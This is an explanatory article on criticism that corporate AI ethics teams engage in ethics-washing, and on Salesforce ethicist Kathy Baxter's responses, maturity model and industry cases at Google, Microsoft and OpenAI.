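# Ethics-washing criticism of corporate AI ethics teams and Kathy Baxter's replies

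## What ethics-washing means and why company teams were accused of it

Ethics-washing is the use of ethical principles, teams or language to look responsible, or to ward off regulation, without changing what a company does. The word is modeled on "greenwashing", the term for hollow environmental claims. Critics have applied it to the AI ethics teams that large technology companies employ to find and reduce harms from their own AI. They say these teams lack the power to change products and mainly serve the company's reputation. Google, Microsoft, IBM, Facebook, Salesforce and Sony all had such a team by 2021, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. Kathy Baxter, who founded and leads the ethical AI practice at the business-software company Salesforce, has argued since 2019 that these teams can have real influence. She says they need executive support, a place inside product development,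 and metrics that can stop a launch.

### Where the term came from

Scholars have used the word "ethics-washing" since 2018. *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) credits it to a talk Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge that May. Wagner, a technology policy researcher in Vienna, was writing about governments as much as companies, and argued that officials who could not or would not regulate technology had taken up ethics as the "easy" or "soft" option. The European Commission, for instance, planned to draft voluntary AI ethics guidelines based on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and Wagner asked why it did not simply enforce the Charter. Wagner's company example was Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, which had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. At a conference panel, a member of DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved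 and blamed the British government for the data sharing.

Wagner proposed six minimum tests for taking ethics work seriously, rather than dismissing all of it. An organisation should involve outsiders early and regularly, accept independent external oversight, and explain how it reaches decisions. It should also justify its choice of values, avoid using ethics as a substitute for rights, and state what happens when its commitments conflict with the law.

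Later writers applied the term more directly to companies. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, defines ethics-washing as adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would demand real concessions. That definition includes a motive, which outsiders can rarely prove. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, uses a looser definition, in which ethics has become a reputational asset instead of a binding constraint. Under this definition, a company can be guilty of ethics-washing without anyone having planned it, and a critic needs to show only that the ethics work doesn't constrain the company.

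The criticism soon drew critics of its own. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, used "ethics bashing" for the opposite error of treating ethics itself as a communications strategy because companies have used it as one. On this view, anyone who calls a company's ethics board a sham is making a moral argument, and so cannot consistently reject moral argument. But Bietti also concluded, in a longer version of the paper for the special issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), that many internal ethics efforts "largely remain a façade", with some exceptions. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, writes that most people now know the term "ethics-washing", and warns that criticism of AI can become a way for people to obscure their own responsibility for the values in these systems.

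### Three claims inside one accusation

The accusation against company teams usually bundles three claims, and critics often offer evidence for one as if it proved the others.

The plainest charge is that the teams cannot stop a product. Company rules that let a team advise but not refuse would support this, as would cases in which a team objected and the product went out unchanged. A documented launch that a team blocked, at real cost to the company, would count against it. Green writes that company ethics boards and principles lack the authority to veto projects, and *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a Stanford interview study, found that ethics workers struggled to get their work prioritised against product launches. IBM announced in June 2020 that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition, but Bietti attributes that decision to political pressure after the death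 of George Floyd, not to IBM's internal ethics process. This evidence is suggestive, but companies seldom publicise the products they have dropped, so outsiders would miss most of an ethics team's successes and could not easily tell if it had none.

Any company that mentions its ethics team in public gets some credit for having one, but this is only weak evidence that the team exists for public relations. A critic has to show more, for example that the company pays to display ethics but not to change products, or that it holds back ethics work that embarrasses it. Costly changes that a company made without advertising them would be evidence against the claim. Green cites an ethnography of Silicon Valley in which showing how seriously a company took ethics mattered more than real changes to a product. Green also quotes an outside researcher who came away from a stalled anti-harassment project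 at Twitter thinking the company cared more about deflecting criticism than about solving the problem. But Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, interviewed people in industry, activism and academia and found considerable variation in how firms use ethics, which is a reason not to judge all companies alike.

Bietti's version of the publicity charge is harder to answer because it applies even to a sincere team that does some good. Such a team can persuade the public that a contested practice is now acceptable, which gives the company what Bietti calls a "legitimacy buffer". Improving the team would not remove this problem and might make it worse.

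Finally, critics say that companies cut the teams when they become costly. Relevant evidence includes whether a team lost jobs soon after it had obstructed something, whether it lost a larger share of its staff than the rest of the company, and whether anyone took over its work. A team that kept all its staff through a round of layoffs, or whose members kept their authority after moving elsewhere, would be a counterexample. "Costly" can also refer to either salaries or interference. If a company drops a team to save salaries in a bad year, that shows that the team was a low priority, but not that the company was punishing it for interfering.

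The claims are hard to reconcile. A team that can't stop anything gives a company little reason to remove it beyond saving on payroll, so a team removed for getting in the way must have had some power. A company should also want to keep a team that exists for publicity, since closing it produces bad headlines.

### The dispute at Google

The best-known case was at Google. In spring 2019, the company had already announced an outside advisory council on AI and withdrawn it about a week later, after 2,556 of its workers signed a petition against one of the members. A later dispute involving its own staff did more damage. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team, and in 2020 they and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the text-generating systems that are central to Google's business.

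Gebru gave her account in an email to an internal list for women and their allies in the Google Brain research division. Platformer published it in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. She wrote that she had sent the draft to more than thirty researchers and had told the public relations and policy staff about the work before writing began. For two months, she wrote, those staff only asked her for updates. Then, at a meeting called with a few hours' notice, her manager's manager told her to retract the paper by 27 November. Her own manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but she was not allowed to know who had written them. According to Vice, Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google met certain conditions, including openness about the review. If it did not, she offered to negotiate a date for leaving. Her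 employment ended in early December, shortly after the email.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, described the same events differently in a message to employees that Platformer also printed. He wrote that the authors shared the paper one day before its deadline, although the company required two weeks, and submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. According to Dean, the reviewers then found that it ignored research on more efficient models and on ways of reducing bias. He wrote that Gebru demanded to know everyone he and a colleague had consulted, said she would leave if she was not told, and that Google accepted her decision to resign. Gebru has always said that Google fired her, and Vice reported that her manager, Samy Bengio, knew of no resignation.

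Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) reported that Google had locked her out of her corporate email the month before, after she had, according to a source, searched for evidence to support Gebru's claim of discrimination. Google said a review had found multiple violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. The same day, it told staff it had finished investigating Gebru's exit. It did not release the findings but announced policy changes, such as tying executives' pay to diversity and inclusion efforts.

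Whether Gebru resigned matters less to the ethics-washing charge than the attention to that question suggests. Even by Dean's account, senior managers decided whether the company's ethics researchers could publish criticism of a technology the company depended on. Green relates that journalists soon found Google had widened its review of papers on "sensitive topics" and had told researchers to "strike a positive tone". This is fairly strong evidence for the publicity claim, at least at Google, but weak evidence that ethics teams cannot stop products, because the dispute was over a paper rather than a product launch.

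Gebru told VentureBeat in 2021 that people should be skeptical of anything corporations produce in the name of ethics, because it "serves as PR" and makes them look good. She still thought it was important for someone to do the work, but didn't think it was possible without strong labor and whistleblower protection laws. Mitchell, who had lost the same job, disagreed, telling the same reporter that she still believed ethical AI work was possible in industry, where profit was one more value to weigh.

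### The cuts of 2022 and 2023

From the start of 2022 to March 2023 technology companies laid off more than 300,000 people, and ethics staff were among them. Bove (2023), in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, gathers the reported cases, relying partly on the *Financial Times*. Apart from the end of Microsoft's ethics and society team, they are these:

- September 2022: Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team of around two dozen engineers and ethics researchers. Meta said that most of them were still at the company and had moved to product teams.
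- November 2022: Twitter cut its ethical AI team less than a week after Elon Musk became chief executive, and days before it laid off thousands of other employees. The report gives no figure for the team.
- March 2023: Amazon laid off the ethical AI unit at Twitch, its live-streaming service, again with no figure.
- By March 2023: Google had ended an unspecified number of responsible AI jobs, according to the *Financial Times*. A Google spokesperson called this inaccurate and said that the company was still investing in the teams.

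Only Meta's entry has a headcount, and none compares the team's losses with those of the whole company, so the list is not enough to tell whether ethics staff fared worse than their colleagues. It does show how quickly such a team can disappear. Twitter's researchers knew that Musk intended to eliminate them and rushed out months of research before he arrived. Nothing in the list links the cuts at Meta, Twitter or Twitch to a product the team had delayed.

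### Kathy Baxter and her maturity model

Baxter came to AI ethics from user research, the study of how people use products and what they need from them. She started at Oracle in 1998, also worked at eBay, and spent a decade at Google before joining Salesforce in 2015. Business Insider's *How Salesforce's AI ethics chief pitched her own job* (2019) reports that in 2018 she wrote a description for a new job, AI ethics architect, and sent it to Salesforce's chief scientist, Richard Socher. Socher forwarded it to the chief executive, Marc Benioff, and six days later she had the job. The World Economic Forum's profile page, *Kathy Baxter*, now lists her as vice president and principal architect for responsible AI and technology. Her practice is part of Salesforce's Office of Ethical and Humane Use, which the company launched in 2018.

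Baxter has a stake in the question. Business Insider noted in 2019 that part of her job was PR, which meant attending conferences and telling people about Salesforce's approach to AI. In 2021 she told VentureBeat that her office's work was policy, product, and "evangelism/education", which included discussing regulation with members of government. Her statements are therefore partly an example of what the critics describe. They are still worth considering because few outsiders know how such a team works from day to day, but her account of its successes needs independent support.

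Baxter gave her fullest answer to the criticism in 2021 in *AI Ethics Maturity Model*, which describes four stages through which a company's ethics practice develops. She based the stages on her work at Salesforce with Yoav Schlesinger and on conversations with peers at other large American companies, so they reflect practitioners' experience rather than a study.

In the *ad hoc* stage, a few employees with no formal standing begin to ask whether the company should build something, not only whether it can. Creating the first full-time role can take a year or more, and the lone expert who fills it reviews the work only of people who are already persuaded. The practice becomes *organized and repeatable* once executives support it. The company then agrees on principles, forms a team, trains its employees, and adds ethics reviews to its existing product reviews, often near the end of development.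 In the *managed and sustainable* stage, the reviews run throughout development, and the company starts to measure bias and check what its products do after release. In the last stage, *optimized and innovative*, product plans formally include repairs to known ethical problems, and poor scores on ethics measures can block a launch.

Baxter concedes much of the critics' argument. She writes that taking a generic set of principles and putting it on the company website will probably be "little more than 'ethics washing'" and change very little. She also places the formal power to block a launch in the final stage. A company could therefore have an ethics team, principles and a training programme for years before the team had a regular way to stop a product, and during that time the critics' claim about power would largely be true of it. Bietti thinks this condition is mostly permanent, because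 the company pays for the work and makes the final decision, while Baxter treats it as a phase that a company can outgrow.

Baxter's model includes little or no outside control, which Wagner made a minimum requirement. Salesforce's list of practices includes an advisory council and external ethics review of high-risk research papers, but none of the four stages requires that anyone outside the company be able to overrule it. The model also doesn't cover decline. Its stages go from the first awkward question to the blocked launch, and Baxter does not describe what happens to a practice whose executives lose interest or leave. She wrote the model before the layoffs of 2022 and 2023 and does not appear to have commented on them publicly.

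## Executive support and the authority to refuse

Baxter's first condition is support from the top of the company. In 2021 she told VentureBeat that she couldn't "stress enough the importance of the culture and the DNA". She said an ethics team starts from a much more tenuous place in a company without an "idea of stakeholder capitalism", by which she meant the company seeing itself as part of the community it sells to.

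Baxter returned to the point around early 2024 in *Managing the Risks of Generative AI with Kathy Baxter*, an interview with Fiddler AI, which sells tools for monitoring AI. She thought the five aspects of a safety culture that the safety expert Patrick Hudson had identified also applied to AI ethics, and that leadership was the most important. She also wanted accountability. Hundreds of people may each look after some part of a language model's safety, she said, and when something goes wrong nobody can work out who is to blame.

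One answer she described comes from Missy Cummings, a former fighter pilot who has worked with the US Department of Transportation. Many people check a new plane, but one test pilot makes the final flight and signs a statement that it is safe. Cummings wants a "chief AI test pilot" to do the same for AI systems that can injure people, such as self-driving cars.

A required signature would establish who is responsible, but it would give the signer little power unless they could withhold it without losing their job and the company then held the product back. Baxter's maturity model includes a rule to protect ethics staff who object. She calls them "neutral evaluators" and writes that companies should not evaluate them on product launches or revenue, or penalise them for identifying risks or trying to prevent a launch. This rule belongs to the second of the model's four stages, but the formal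 power to block a launch comes only in the fourth.

Her own appointment shows how quickly a role can be created when the chief executive is willing. Marc Benioff approved it within six days, while her model allows a year or more. The comparison slightly overstates Salesforce's speed, because Baxter had been building an ethical AI practice since 2016, according to the World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2022), a case study prepared in collaboration with the company. She also told Business Insider that Socher, the chief scientist, was bringing her into conversations with Benioff before she had the title. Even with that access, she did not think agreement in principle counted for much. In January 2019 she wrote that an ethicist in Silicon Valley meets apathy more than hostility, as people nod and then there is "radio silence".

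### What ethics staff at other companies reported

Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin, Andrew Smart and Riitta Katila heard much the same from ethics staff elsewhere. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, they interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom had worked on responsible AI, mostly at companies with 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. They had approached more than 150 people, but many declined, citing non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The sample is therefore small and probably leaves out some of the people with the most to tell. The fieldwork dates from around 2022, and the paper anonymizes the people and the companies.

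The paper's main idea is decoupling, a gap between the policy that leaders announce and what product teams do. In Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), Ali compared it to a school principal who announces a teaching policy but has little control over what happens in each classroom. The principal may be sincere, so decoupling can produce what critics call ethics-washing without anyone intending it.

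Product teams were mostly friendly to the ethics staff. Kate, a doctoral student who had held ethics roles at several companies, said colleagues told her how happy they were to take part. Problems arose when taking part took time. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when an ethical issue got in the way of a launch. Some ethics staff asked for a delay to fix a problem, and the manager in charge refused. Ali told Stanford HAI that someone with more authority only had to speak up, but that this wasn't happening because "all of the incentives are around launching the product immediately".

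The staff had no authority of their own, so they had to persuade product teams one at a time. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, would find out who had the most influence on a team before presenting his results to it. Ayesha, another doctoral student, had to limit her messages to engineers to keep their goodwill. People doing this kind of work tended to concentrate on the teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on the rest, which presumably included some that needed the most attention. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they had built, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

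Accounts from outside the ethics teams were not encouraging either. Siva, a director at a large technology company, bristled at the suggestion that he might have consulted its fairness team. He said that ethical issues rarely surfaced there because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The authors also contacted ten product managers they knew at big technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of an AI ethics team at their company.

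Baxter told Fiddler AI that colleagues who see ethics staff as "the ethics police" stop talking to them and look for ways around them. She therefore treats tact as part of doing the job well, whereas the Stanford paper treats it as what people fall back on when their employer has given them no authority. An ethics team with the power to refuse would still need tact, because it relies on colleagues to tell it what they are building. Without that power, however, the decision stays with whoever controls the launch date.

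The study supports Baxter's condition fairly directly, since many interviewees named weak support from leadership as their main problem. It also suggests that few companies meet the condition. Ayesha pointed out that her team would not have existed without some support from leaders, but she wanted them to commit time and staff, make early reviews compulsory, and let ethics workers require changes before a launch. Only a small minority of interviewees described anything like that. At their companies, each new project began with a compulsory impact assessment, and a committee had to approve any "sensitive use". Even so, the authors think "ethics washing" is too simple a description of their findings, because staff without formal power did sometimes get products changed.

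A survey of algorithm auditors by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), which the Stanford authors cite, is consistent with this. In it, 80% of the auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out, though a single ignored recommendation was enough to count.

### Salesforce's rules for its customers

Salesforce gives its ethics office more access to senior leadership than most of the Stanford interviewees had. By 2022, the first goal in the company-wide plan had included ethics and inclusion for several years. According to the World Economic Forum, the office also took part in quarterly reviews with the executive team and met with a board committee. It is harder to establish whether this access gives the office authority. The best public evidence is Salesforce's rules on what customers may do with its software.

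In her 2021 model, Baxter writes that Salesforce does not let customers use its vision AI, which analyses images, for facial recognition. She does not explain who proposed the rule, who approved it, or how much business Salesforce lost because of it.

In April 2019 Salesforce changed its acceptable use policy to bar customers from using its software to sell automatic and semi-automatic firearms. Business Insider reported that the ban extended to marketing, customer service and order fulfilment for those weapons. It also covered 3D-printed guns, guns without serial numbers and some accessories, according to Fox Business' *Salesforce says some firearms can no longer be sold using company software*. A spokesperson said the company had reviewed similar policies in the industry and talked to "internal and external stakeholders". The Sun Journal reported that Benioff declined to comment and that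 the e-commerce company Shopify had adopted a similar rule the year before.

The World Economic Forum's case study credits the gun rule to a process the ethics office runs with its Ethical Use Advisory Council, a group of outside experts, executives and front-line employees. The process starts when an employee or the office raises a concern. The office asks how directly Salesforce's technology contributes to the harm, how badly the use conflicts with the company's values, and whether acting would reduce the harm. It also considers the legal and political situation and what other leading technology companies are doing. A subcommittee of the council then reviews the office's recommendation, usually over several meetings, before the recommendation goes to executives.

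The council's role is advisory, and in 2022 the "final decisions" belonged to Salesforce's co-chief executives. Salesforce's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) still described the council as guiding the office's "recommendations to leadership". The decisions therefore rest with people who answer to shareholders for revenue, and Baxter wants to keep that pressure away from ethics staff.

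The gun rule is decent evidence that the office can help get a restriction adopted, even one that loses some sales. It doesn't show that the office can refuse anything, because the executives agreed. A better test would be a restriction that the office recommended and the executives disliked, but no such case is public.

### The border and immigration contracts

The office grew out of a contract that Benioff would not drop. In March 2018, US Customs and Border Protection became a Salesforce customer, contracting for recruiting and communications tools. That June, as the government separated migrant children from their parents at the border, more than 650 employees signed a letter asking Benioff to reconsider the contract. Fortune's *Marc Benioff Is 'Proud' of Salesforce Employees Protesting Contracts With Border Authorities* (2018) reported that he refused. In a memo to staff, he called the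 separations immoral but said that Salesforce's software played no part in them. The company pledged $1 million to help the families.

The employees had also asked for policies on ethical use and for changes to the way Salesforce designed its products, and Benioff agreed to much of this. In July he announced the Office of Ethical and Humane Use, and by the end of the year the company had hired Paula Goldman to lead it. Benioff said he did not want to play "ethics whack-a-mole", so the office makes policy for products and, in the words of the World Economic Forum, "not on a customer-by-customer basis". There is a good case for this, since a general rule is harder to bend for a favoured client. But the employees had objected to a particular customer, and the office was not designed to make decisions about individual customers.

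The question came back seven years later, in October 2025, when the *New York Times* obtained internal documents about Salesforce's efforts to win work from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. The Washington Examiner's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff faces new controversy over ICE contract pitch* describes a five-page memo dated 26 August that offered to help ICE hire 10,000 officers and agents "expeditiously", a spreadsheet of possible ICE contracts, and a presentation on how AI could help the agency analyse tips from the public and strengthen its investigations. The documents don't show what ICE bought. Salesforce noted that it had also worked with the Obama and Biden administrations.

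In February 2026 Benioff joked at a company meeting in Las Vegas that ICE agents were in the building keeping tabs on employees who had travelled from abroad, according to 404 Media's *Marc Benioff 'Jokes' ICE Is Watching Salesforce Employees*. More than 1,400 employees then signed a letter demanding that he end the company's business with ICE, according to HR Brew's *Salesforce employees respond to CEO Marc Benioff's insensitive ICE comment* (2026). Salesforce Ben, a news site for people who work with the company's software, said the letter sought clarity about the relationship with ICE, which suggests that many employees did not know how extensive it was. Workers at Google and Palantir raised similar concerns about their employers, according to Semafor's *Corporate leaders face employee pushback over ICE ties* (2026).

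This time the employees could appeal to the company's own ethics rules. TechTarget's *Salesforce layoffs continue as high-ranking executives leave* reports that they worried ICE might use Agentforce, Salesforce's system of AI agents, to process tip-line reports automatically, and that this could violate the company's policies on ethical and humane use. Salesforce forbids customers to use its generative AI for automated decisions with legal effects. A system that sorted tips for an officer to read might comply with that rule, while one that opened a case against someone by itself might not.

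The ethics office exists to answer questions like this, but any answer it has reached is not public. It is also not publicly known whether the office saw the ICE pitch before it went out, whether Goldman or Baxter advised against it, or whether executives overruled anyone. Goldman still held the top ethics post that February, according to Salesforce's *Paula Goldman, EVP, Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer*, but this shows only that the office still existed. The office could have objected and been overruled, approved the pitch, or never been consulted.

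### Protection when executives change their minds

Even real executive support can end if the chief executive withdraws it or leaves. Twitter cut its ethical AI team soon after Elon Musk took over. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, has stayed, but his public positions have changed. Baxter told Business Insider in 2019 that his stance on ethical issues had attracted her to the company. In his book *Trailblazer* and a *New York Times* essay, he had also championed the "stakeholder capitalism" that she later named as the basis for an ethics team. By 2026, a TechTarget columnist thought he had made a 180-degree turn.

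The investor Ron Conway also thought Benioff had changed. In October 2025 he resigned from the board of Salesforce's philanthropic arm after a decade, telling Benioff in an email that he barely recognised the person he had long admired. Conway objected to Benioff's comments on San Francisco, where Benioff had asked President Trump to send the National Guard. His complaint had nothing to do with AI, and a chief executive's politics are a poor measure of how he treats an ethics team. Still, Baxter puts culture first, and a culture that depends so heavily on one person's convictions can change when those convictions change.

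Baxter's rule against penalising ethics staff is a company policy, and the company that adopts it also judges whether it has broken it. The labour and whistleblower laws that Timnit Gebru wants would let a dismissed employee take that question to a court or a regulator.

The Stanford researchers also call for whistleblower protection. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, left because he expected to be the one who discovered a serious problem close to a launch. He would then have had to blow the whistle with "no protections in place" for him. Many interviewees said that people from marginalised backgrounds ran a greater risk when they spoke up, and several cited Gebru as an example.

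Such laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and much of what ethics staff object to is legal. Protecting an objector's job also doesn't stop the product. Gebru did not suggest that legal protection would be enough, and she told VentureBeat that "there's no real independence anywhere".

A recent dispute over safety researchers at OpenAI raised the same question of independence that ethics teams face. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating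 with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Baxter's rule protects people who identify risks or try to stop a launch, but it would not have settled the matter, because OpenAI says it dismissed these three for something else. Google said much the same when it fired Margaret Mitchell. A confidentiality breach can be the real reason for a dismissal or a pretext for it. People outside the company have little way of telling which it was when the employer writes the rule, runs the investigation and keeps the evidence.

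## Ethics work inside product development

An ethics team with strong executive support can still get involved too late to change anything. Ethics staff in the Stanford interviews complained that product teams consulted them late. Baxter's second condition is meant to fix this by having ethics staff work with product teams from the first plan for a feature until after its release.

### From the first plan to the released product

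Each of Salesforce's product groups, which the company calls clouds, presents its plans for the next two or three releases at a planning summit. Baxter said on the Salesforce Developer Podcast (2023) that her team reviews these plans and contacts the product manager when something looks risky. They first discuss whether the feature should exist at all. She told VentureBeat that they also ask where the training data will come from, what biases are already known, and what unintended harm the feature could do. Her team does not work with every product group, because many features carry little risk. Her example of a "boring" one is a model that sorts customer-service requests into refunds, password resets and tax questions.

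Riskier features can go through consequence scanning, a workshop in which a product team lists a feature's intended and unintended effects and plans how to prevent the harmful ones. The British think tank Doteveryone created the method, and Salesforce based its own workshop, Build with Intention, on it, according to the World Economic Forum. Baxter told the podcast Radical AI in 2020 that every role on the product team takes part. This matters because different problems need different people to fix them. A writer can add guidance inside the app if users might misunderstand a feature, but an engineer has to change the software if an administrator could turn on a harmful setting by accident.

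The next step in Baxter's maturity model is testing. Teams measure bias in both the training data and the finished model, try to provoke harmful behaviour, and ask the community for feedback. If they find problems, they retrain the model or add other safeguards. By 2020 Salesforce also had a Data Science Review Board, run by leaders from research and data science, which checked how teams collected data and built models.

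One of Salesforce's first AI features shows why planning is not enough. It predicted which potential customers were most worth pursuing. When the developers added explanations of its scores, they found that the best predictor of a good sales lead was the first name John. The training data contained far more men than women, so the name was standing in for gender. The team removed first and last names from the model and told other teams about the problem. Baxter said in 2023 that none of the company's models used names. A workshop could easily have missed the problem, since few people would think of a first name as a risk.

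Baxter wants the review to continue after launch because lab tests only approximate real-world conditions. She writes that a facial-recognition system might make mistakes equally often for every group, but an innocent Black man it misidentifies is likely to have a different experience from an innocent white woman. A company therefore needs ways to detect harm after release and to let the people affected ask for a remedy.

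### Early review, training and tact

The main argument for early review is practical. Once a model is ready to release, a team can do little about training data that leave out some of the people the system will affect. Baxter told Fiddler AI that companies which test for harmful behaviour only at the end end up putting "Band Aids" on one bad output after another. She had made a similar case as a usability engineer at Oracle, where she and her colleagues calculated that fixing a product after launch cost much more than testing it beforehand.

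Product teams don't necessarily act on this argument. Baxter writes that it may regrettably take "a few painful cases of blocking a launch" before a company moves its ethics reviews earlier. Her second condition therefore depends partly on the authority to block a launch, which most of the Stanford interviewees lacked. A product manager has a much stronger reason to consult an ethicist early if that ethicist could later stop the release.

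Training is supposed to make teams come forward on their own, but Baxter's first attempts did not work. She told Radical AI that she used to give general talks with some of the worst examples of AI she could find. People gasped, praised the presentation and then did nothing. When she followed up, they told her the talk didn't apply to them because they made sales software, not systems for predicting crime or recommending parole. She concluded that training had to address a team's own product and each person's job, since an engineer and a content writer can do different things about the same problem.

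Salesforce has since trained 4,900 employees over two years through an ethics session in its boot camp for new technology, marketing and product staff, according to the World Economic Forum. That figure only measures attendance, and Baxter's own experience shows that people can attend and agree without changing anything they do.

Early review also depends on tact, because the release plans contain only what product groups put in them, and a product manager who sees ethics staff as "the ethics police" has good reason to keep the description vague. Baxter advises calling people in rather than calling them out, and assuming that a colleague who suggests something harmful may know nothing about the group it would hurt. She also thinks the job needs a calm temperament, because people react strongly when they feel someone is threatening their values. She told Radical AI that such arguments just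 use up "relationship capital".

### The hybrid structure and the 2021 move

As a company grows, one central team can't know every product well. Baxter describes a hybrid structure as one option in the last stage of her model. A central team owns the standards and designs new processes, while ethicists inside the product teams give advice that fits what each team is building. She does not think one structure suits every company. She told Fiddler AI that a small firm may have only one person who can guide a risk assessment, while a large one may have both a central team and specialists spread across the organisation.

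Until 2021, Salesforce's Office of Ethical and Humane Use was part of the Office of Equality, Baxter's ethical AI practice belonged to AI research, and the specialists who make products accessible to disabled people worked in user experience. That year, the company brought these groups together under Paula Goldman and placed them inside the organisation that builds its products. According to the World Economic Forum, the aim was to influence product policy, design and development more directly, and to pool resources.

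The move brought the office closer to the people whose decisions it aimed to change, but also made it part of the organisation it reviews. It had previously been in the Office of Equality, outside the product hierarchy, with a direct line to the chief executive. It kept its quarterly reviews with executives and its meetings with a board committee, so it did not depend entirely on the product side. The case study gives no example of a product that turned out differently because of the move, and two of its four lead authors worked for the Salesforce team it describes.

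The team appears to have grown. Baxter called it "pretty small" in 2020, and in July 2024 she said, without giving figures, that generative AI had brought "a whole lot more people" onto it, according to Tech Brew's *Salesforce’s principal AI ethicist on the state of AI regulation worldwide* (2024).

### A sentiment model and a zip code

Baxter's best example of a product team accepting a trade-off involves a sentiment model, which classifies text as positive or negative. Early in its development, an engineer noticed a type of bias. Baxter told Radical AI that the team found a small fix that "decreased their accuracy by only two percent". The product manager told her he would "happily trade that off".

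Her wording could mean that accuracy fell by two percentage points or by two percent of its original value. A model that was right 90% of the time would drop to 88% on the first reading and 88.2% on the second. She did not say what the bias was or how much of it the fix removed.

The story supports her case for early review and for spreading the work, since an engineer spotted the problem while it was still easy to fix. It is weaker as an answer to the interviewer's question, which was how to convince business people when a fairer model might lose users and revenue. In the story, the fix was small and the product manager was willing, and Baxter mentioned no lost revenue. She said such decisions become "no brainers" in a company with the right culture, but the critics are worried about the decisions that remain difficult.

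Her other example concerns customers who build their own models with Einstein, Salesforce's AI software. A bank might leave race out of a model that decides who gets a loan and still discriminate by race, because in the United States a zip code is often a proxy for race, meaning that it indicates the race of the people who live there. Baxter traces this to redlining, the past practice of denying mortgages to people in Black neighbourhoods.

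In 2020 Salesforce described how one of its tools, Einstein Discovery, handles fields that can stand in for sensitive data. An administrator at the customer's company marks fields such as age, race and gender as sensitive. The software flags other fields that correlate strongly with them as possible proxies, and the administrator decides whether to remove those. Salesforce leaves the choice to the customer because the right answer depends on the use. A college that has to admit students from its own state may have a good reason to use zip codes, while a bank that uses them to decide on loans may be discriminating.

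The warning is a real change to the product, and it can help customers the ethics team will never meet. But customers can dismiss it, and Salesforce keeps the sale either way. Baxter told Business Insider in 2019 that the company couldn't see its customers' data or models, so it would have trouble knowing how often they followed the advice.

Neither example shows what happens when an ethical objection would cost the company serious money. Baxter may not see this as a gap, because she told Radical AI that the choice between profit and doing good was false. That is often true, particularly when a fix costs two percent. But a product team under pressure to beat a competitor to market may have to choose between them, and these examples show little about how an ethicist on that team would fare.

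### Independence or integration

Critics of integration worry that an ethicist in a product group may need its manager's approval for a promotion, or may come to share the group's deadlines and hopes for the product. Baxter writes that "independence is required for honesty and integrity", and her rule against judging ethics staff on launches or revenue is meant to protect that independence. But she does not specify whether the specialists in her hybrid structure report to the central team or to the product manager. The rule would be much easier to enforce if they reported to the central team.

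Independent staff have the opposite problem, because a product team can ignore them. They may also learn about a product only when it is nearly finished.

After her dispute with Google, Timnit Gebru strongly favoured independence for researchers. She told VentureBeat in 2021 that they should be able to criticise their company openly, and gave Microsoft Research as a good example of a group seen as separate from the rest of its company. But she did not want all ethics staff to be independent, because a company can point to a separate team as proof that it cares and then ignore its work, and because she had found it useful in some projects to be close to the product. "I do think it needs to be all of it," she said. Margaret Mitchell also saw value in both arrangements. She called the choice between them "one of the fundamental tensions" in putting ethical AI into practice, and saw the difficulty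 as how to divide the work.

Sony's arrangement in 2021 suggests that a company can review products early without moving the reviewers into the product organisation. Its ethics office was based at corporate headquarters and assessed AI products across the business, using information that product teams had to submit. Alice Xiang, who led Sony's AI ethics work, said the process began before anyone had written any code. The programme was less than a year old, so it shows how a company can design such a process but not how well it works. Still, compulsory early review gives a team outside the product organisation much of the access that Baxter seeks through integration.

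### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft's ethics and society team did the kind of work that Baxter recommends. The company's Office of Responsible AI wrote the rules, and the team helped product designers apply them. It created a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harm a product might do. A former employee said in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* that colleagues would read the office's principles and not see how they applied, so the team showed them how and wrote new rules where the company had none.

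In 2020 the team had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 left it with about seven. Most of the others moved elsewhere in Microsoft.

Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting at which John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, explained the change. He said that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were putting very high pressure on staff to get OpenAI's latest models to customers "at a very high speed". One employee asked him to reconsider, citing the company's negative effects on society. He refused, but said that the team was "evolving" rather than going away. He said more of the effort would go into the individual product teams, and the central hub would hand over some of its responsibilities.

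The people who stayed said the smaller team struggled to carry out its plans. On 6 March 2023, Montgomery called them to an online meeting, where they learned that Microsoft was eliminating the team as part of layoffs of 10,000 employees across the company.

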